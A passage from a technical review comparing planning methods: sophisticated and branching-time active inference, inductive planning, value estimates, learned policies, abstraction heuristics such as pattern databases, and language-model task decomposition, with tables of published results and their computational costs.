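A standard active inference agent might still read the sign, because expected free energy rewards information for its own sake. A sophisticated agent also counts the steps the information will save. According to *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), earlier work proved that the sophisticated agent's recursion gives the best possible policy for any finite horizon, while the standard scheme guarantees this only for one-step planning.

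The guarantee requires far more computation. In *On efficient computation in active inference*, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) estimate the number of calculations needed for a problem with eight actions, a hundred hidden states and a horizon of fifteen steps. The standard scheme takes 100 × 8¹⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁵. Sophisticated inference takes (100 × 8)¹⁵, or about 3.5 × 10⁴³, because its tree branches on outcomes as well as actions.

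Friston, Da Costa and colleagues therefore stop following any action or outcome whose probability falls below a threshold such as 1/16. This makes the search practical, but Paul and colleagues point out that it is no longer guaranteed to find a preferred observation, which may lie deeper along an abandoned branch. It can also hide rare dangers, because a threshold of 1/16 excludes an outcome with a 5% chance, however bad that outcome would be.

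Branching-time active inference avoids much of this computation because its tree branches only on actions, not on possible observations. Champion, Da Costa and colleagues link passing scores back towards the present with sophisticated inference, and passing them forwards with the standard scheme. But the belief at each node is a forecast from what the agent knows now. In the two-door example, the agent would forecast that each door still has a probability of one half after it reads the sign. It could choose the right door once it had read the sign, but it could not count that benefit when planning.

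### What the published timings compare

*Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* reports results for three successive versions of the method on one task, in which the agent must move squares to the bottom-left corner of an image and ellipses and hearts to the bottom-right. Scores are average rewards rescaled to percentages, so an agent that leaves the image near the correct corner gets partial credit. The first version scored 96.9% in 5.1 seconds, the second scored 98.6% in 17.5 seconds, and the third scored 100% in 2.56 seconds.

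These headline figures come from different settings. The first two versions group neighbouring positions into blocks, because they need a separate state for every combination of shape and position. The block size makes a large difference:

| Version | Positions per block side | Expansions | Score | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 50 | 96.9% | 5.1 s |
| Second | 4 | 50 | 97.7% | 0.24 s |
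| Second | 2 | 50 | 98.6% | 17.5 s |
| Third | 4 | 50 | 97.7% | 1.28 s |
| Third | 1 | 150 | 100% | 2.56 s |

With the same blocks, the second version was about twenty times faster than the first and scored slightly higher. It took 17.5 seconds only when the blocks were smaller.

The third version's timings are also less precise than they look. The standard deviation is 12.8 seconds for an average of 1.28, and 18.0 seconds for an average of 2.56, as would happen if one or two of the 100 runs had taken about 128 seconds and the rest had taken zero. The program may have used a clock that advanced in large jumps, in which case the averages are only rough estimates. The table therefore can't show whether the third version is slower than the second with the same blocks.

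The third version's main advance is that it can represent full detail. It tracks the shape, scale, orientation and two coordinates separately. A single joint state would need 33 × 32 × 3 × 40 × 6 = 760,320 values, while the separate variables need 33 + 32 + 3 + 40 + 6 = 114. The forecasts are approximate because they treat the variables as independent. Separating the variables reduces the number of states the planner has to handle, but not the number of action sequences.

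All three versions also rely on abstraction. The environment repeats each chosen action eight times, so crossing 32 positions takes four decisions. The blocks are macro-states, and the agent loses some reward by using them. With blocks of eight, the first version scored 88.5%, partly because the agent could not tell whether a shape was in the corner or seven positions away. But coarse states can help when the search is short. At 50 expansions, the third version scored 99.6% with blocks of two and only 72% in full detail.

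### Estimating what lies beyond the search

If a planner has a good estimate of each state's value, it can search only a few steps ahead and use that estimate for everything beyond. If the estimate is exact, looking one step ahead is enough. This value function is the learned counterpart of the terminal cost in receding-horizon control. With four options per step, replacing a twenty-step search with a five-step one reduces the number of sequences from about 1.1 trillion to 1,024.

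The quality of the plan depends on the accuracy of the value estimate. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε in every state, and the agent searches h steps ahead and replans after every step, a standard result in dynamic programming limits the loss to 2γ^h ε / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 19.8 for a one-step search, 18.1 for ten steps and 7.3 for a hundred. At long horizons, a slightly deeper search does little to make up for a poor estimate in the worst case.

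Paul and colleagues show how an active inference agent can learn such an estimate as a set of preferences. In their grid, an agent that preferred only the goal had to plan all eight steps to find the best move. When its preferences also increased along the way to the goal, four steps were enough. With four moves per step, this reduces the number of sequences from 65,536 to 256. The agent learns from experience by updating

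c(o) ← (1 − η) c(o) + η × exp(r) × c(o′),

where c(o) is how desirable observation o is, r is the reward received, o′ is the next observation and η is the learning rate. If every step carries a reward of −1, desirability spreads back from the goal and shrinks by a factor of 0.37 per step. For a goal with a desirability of 1, places one, two and three steps away settle at about 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. Ten steps away, the value is 0.00005, so small learning errors can hide which direction is better.

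Successor representations also give no clear direction when the goal is too far away, as Rangarajan and Rao's flat agent showed in large mazes, but they adapt at once when the goal moves. An ordinary value function suits a problem with one goal that the agent faces many times. A hierarchy helps when the goal is distant because it gives the agent a nearby subgoal, for which the estimates again distinguish good moves from bad ones.

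### Working backwards from the goal

A forward search may examine the same state along thousands of routes. A planner that works backwards from the goal can evaluate each state once per time step, however many routes lead to it.

Paul and colleagues' agent computes expected free energy backwards from the horizon. It scores the last action first, then uses those scores to score the action before it, and so on back to the present. For fifteen steps, a hundred states and eight actions, this fills a table of about 12,000 entries, whereas sophisticated inference would need 3.5 × 10⁴³ calculations. Their method's computation grows linearly with the length of the horizon.

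This seems to contradict Nuijten and de Vries, who concluded that dynamic programming over states does not work for expected free energy. The difference is that the table has an entry for each observation and action, not for each belief. Two agents that see the same thing therefore get the same score for each action, even if only one of them has read the sign. The table works well when the agent can learn nearly everything from the present observation, but it cannot represent the value of remembering something.

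Inductive planning simplifies the backward calculation further. The agent works back from the goal to find states that would put the goal out of reach, and avoids them. This method let the Pong agent described earlier anticipate distant hits. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) add a large penalty H to actions that lead to such states, and the agent chooses by G + H. It still looks only one step forward, and it can choose the most informative of the actions that avoid the penalty.

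The researchers tested this on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with four coloured balls and 360 arrangements. They set 100 problems and allowed 12 moves for each. An agent without inductive planning moved towards arrangements that resembled the target, and solved only the problems that needed four moves or fewer. With inductive planning, the agent solved all 100, including those that needed eight moves or more. It could work back as many as 64 moves within milliseconds.

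The planner is fast because it treats each move as either possible or impossible. A move counts as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold, so the planner only has to combine tables of ones and zeros. But with a threshold of 5%, it treats a move with a 10% chance of success the same as a nearly certain one, so the agent may choose a short route that usually fails.

Preferences that limit the route also become all-or-nothing constraints. In one maze, the agent disliked black squares. When the dislike was mild, the backward search still included those squares, and the agent took a shortcut across one. When the dislike was strong, the search excluded them, and the agent took a path of about 20 steps around them.

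Friston and colleagues acknowledge that inductive planning needs a precise goal and precise knowledge of which states can follow which. The list of states must also be short enough to work through. The 360 arrangements give a table of 129,600 possible transitions, but a standard Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks has about 3.5 billion arrangements. With an exact goal and a manageable table, inductive planning avoids the detours that a hierarchy can cause. If there are too many states, a hierarchy that drops some of the variables may be the only practical option.

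### Acting without a search

A learned policy moves the computation into training. At run time, a network maps the current state to an action, so the computation per decision no longer depends on the horizon.

Fountas, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, combine such a policy with tree search. Their agent trains a "habitual" network to reproduce the actions that tree search has chosen, and the network then helps determine which branches later searches try first. The agent also stops planning once one action has a clear majority of the search's visits, so familiar situations take less computation than new ones.

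A policy trained only on familiar situations still outputs an action in a new one, with no indication that the situation is new. A planner with an accurate model, by contrast, can work out the consequences of a new goal. In Xu and colleagues' robot experiment, for example, policies pretrained on short excerpts of the Tower of Hanoi made almost no progress on the full task, while the hierarchical planner completed it.

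A policy is the better choice when decisions have to be fast and the task changes little. Many hierarchies therefore use one at the lowest level, where the subgoals are close and similar movements recur.

### Using the coarse solution only as a guide

All the hierarchical planners described so far follow the upper level's choices, at least until they replan. A planner can instead search the detailed space and use the abstraction only to estimate each state's distance from the goal. In the room with two doors, refinement with a macro-action for the north door produced a 16-step plan. A detailed search guided by the estimate "at least one step to the next room" would consider both doors and find the 4-step route.

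Holte, in *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, gives the example of a Rubik's Cube with all the corner pieces painted black. Solving this cube means putting only the edge pieces in place. Any solution of the real cube also solves this one, so the easier cube never needs more moves. The length of its shortest solution is therefore an admissible heuristic for the real cube, meaning that it never exceeds the true distance to the goal.

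The standard search algorithm A* uses this bound to find the shortest plan. For each partial plan, it adds the steps already taken to the estimated steps remaining, and it extends the plan with the lowest total. If it selects a complete plan of 20 steps, every other partial plan has a total of at least 20. Since the estimates are never too high, none of those plans can lead to a shorter solution.

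A poor abstraction makes the estimates too low, so the search examines more states, but the plan is still the shortest. A planner that refines a coarse plan, however, can produce a long plan even when every refinement succeeds. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that admissibility and refinability are largely independent. An abstraction can give admissible estimates even though some of its plans cannot be refined, and it can give estimates that are too high even though all of its plans can be refined.

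This is probably much of the reason classical planning moved from refinement to heuristics. Bäckström and Jonsson note that researchers still use refinement in path planning and in model checking, which tests whether a system can reach a forbidden state. On a road map, most coarse routes can be carried out, and a slightly longer route is often acceptable.

Guaranteeing the shortest plan gives up much of the saving from abstraction. A common way to supply the estimates is a pattern database, a table that stores the distance from each abstract state to the goal. Richard Korf analysed how the size of this table affects search and derived the relation

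M × t = n, with M = m / (1 + log m).

Here n is the size of the full search tree, t is the number of nodes the search examines, and m is the number of entries in the table. If m and t are equal, each is the square root of n. For a 24-step plan with four options per step, the search would examine about 17 million nodes and use a table with as many entries. The best two-level hierarchy in the earlier table needed 5,632 sequences, but only under favourable assumptions and without a guarantee of finding the shortest plan.

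Both the table and the search still grow exponentially with the length of the plan. The edge pieces of a Rubik's Cube alone have about 981 billion arrangements. In one of the workarounds Holte describes, for a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes, a planner splits the stack into groups, looks up each group in the same small table and adds the results. With this method, going from 20 to 40 pancakes made the search only 120 times larger.

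Valtorta showed that computing abstract distances by search may take as much effort as they save. A pattern database, which stores these distances in a table, avoids much of this problem when many tasks share the same goal, because the planner builds the table once and reuses it. The planner can also compute distances only when the search needs them. Holte reports that solving a single problem requires only about 1% of the table.

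### Dividing a task in words

An agent that uses a large language model can write its upper-level plan as text. To arrange a trip, it might list "choose dates, book a flight, find a hotel near the venue", then carry out each item or divide it further. Each item is a subgoal, so the list shortens search in the same way as any other hierarchy. The designer doesn't have to define macro-actions for each new task, because the model has learned from many written descriptions of how people divide tasks.

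A fluent list of steps may not be workable. "Take a taxi to the airport" leaves out how to pay for the ride, just as ABSTRIPS leaves out low-ranked preconditions. Small chances of failure at each step also add up over a long list, as they do when a household robot performs a series of skills.

One remedy is to have a pretrained model suggest steps and a separate world model predict their results. In the robot planner described in *WorldPlanner* (2025), a vision-language-action model, which turns images and written instructions into movements, proposes actions for Monte Carlo tree search, and a simulator predicts the result of each. The pretrained model reduces b by limiting the search to a few sensible actions, while the simulator checks the plan.

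### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | What it reduces | What the agent must learn or be given | Guarantee of the best plan | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | steps in each search | upper-level states, macro-actions and predictions | only under strict conditions | a coarse plan that is impossible or causes a detour |
| Monte Carlo tree search | branches examined | a detailed model | only in the limit of unlimited search | missing a good route that looks bad at first |
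| Sophisticated inference | little, unless it prunes | a detailed model with observations | yes, for a fixed horizon without pruning | too much computation, or ignoring rare outcomes |
| Value function | steps before the search stops | an estimate for every state | only with exact estimates | weak or wrong estimates far from the goal |
| Inductive planning | repeated work on the same states | a precise goal and possible transitions | shortest route if moves are certain | too many states, or reliance on unlikely moves |
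| Learned policy | search at run time | an action for every situation | no | unfamiliar goals or situations |
| Abstraction heuristic | detailed states examined | a lower bound on distance | yes, with a suitable search | a table or search that is still too large |
| Subtasks in words | steps in each search | a pretrained language model | no | a plausible subtask that cannot be carried out |

The table compares properties, not measured performance. Champion, Bowman and Grześ compared branching-time active inference with standard active inference and with POMCP, an established tree search for partially observable problems. POMCP earned about the same reward as branching-time active inference. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues compared an agent that used inductive planning with the same agent without it. Neither study included a hierarchical planner, so their results can't show which method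 would do better on the same task with the same computation.

In practice, planners often combine a hierarchy with another method, most directly by running tree search over macro-actions. In *FLEX-WAM* (2026), each branch of the tree covers 16 or 24 frames of predicted video, and the planner tries five sampled continuations at each expansion. A path of four 16-frame branches covers 64 frames, and there are at most 5⁴ = 625 such paths. The system found plans for Push-T and for a four-by-four puzzle in which the agent has to switch off all the lights. Tree search is useful in such puzzles because many necessary moves bring no immediate improvement. The demonstration shows only one plan for each task, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

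*WorldPlanner* also uses a slower search above a faster controller, but on real robots. A network trained on recordings of unstructured play proposes actions, tree search selects among them, and receding-horizon control generates the movements. *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (2025) joins whole plans during the search. One version connects ready-made plans in a graph before the task begins, which reduces the search needed at run time.

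A hierarchical model can use backward planning at its lower level. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, the upper level of the simulated rodent's model selects each goal in turn, and a penalty based on distance guides the lower level towards it. The backward calculation stays small because each goal is precise and close.

Abstraction heuristics can also shorten the plans that a hierarchy produces. Korf's early method for the Rubik's Cube solved a fixed series of subproblems by brute force, each building on the previous ones. According to Holte, István Hernádvölgyi later used an abstraction heuristic to guide each search. This sped up the searches enough that he could merge several subproblems into one, and the average solution fell from 82.7 moves to 50.3.
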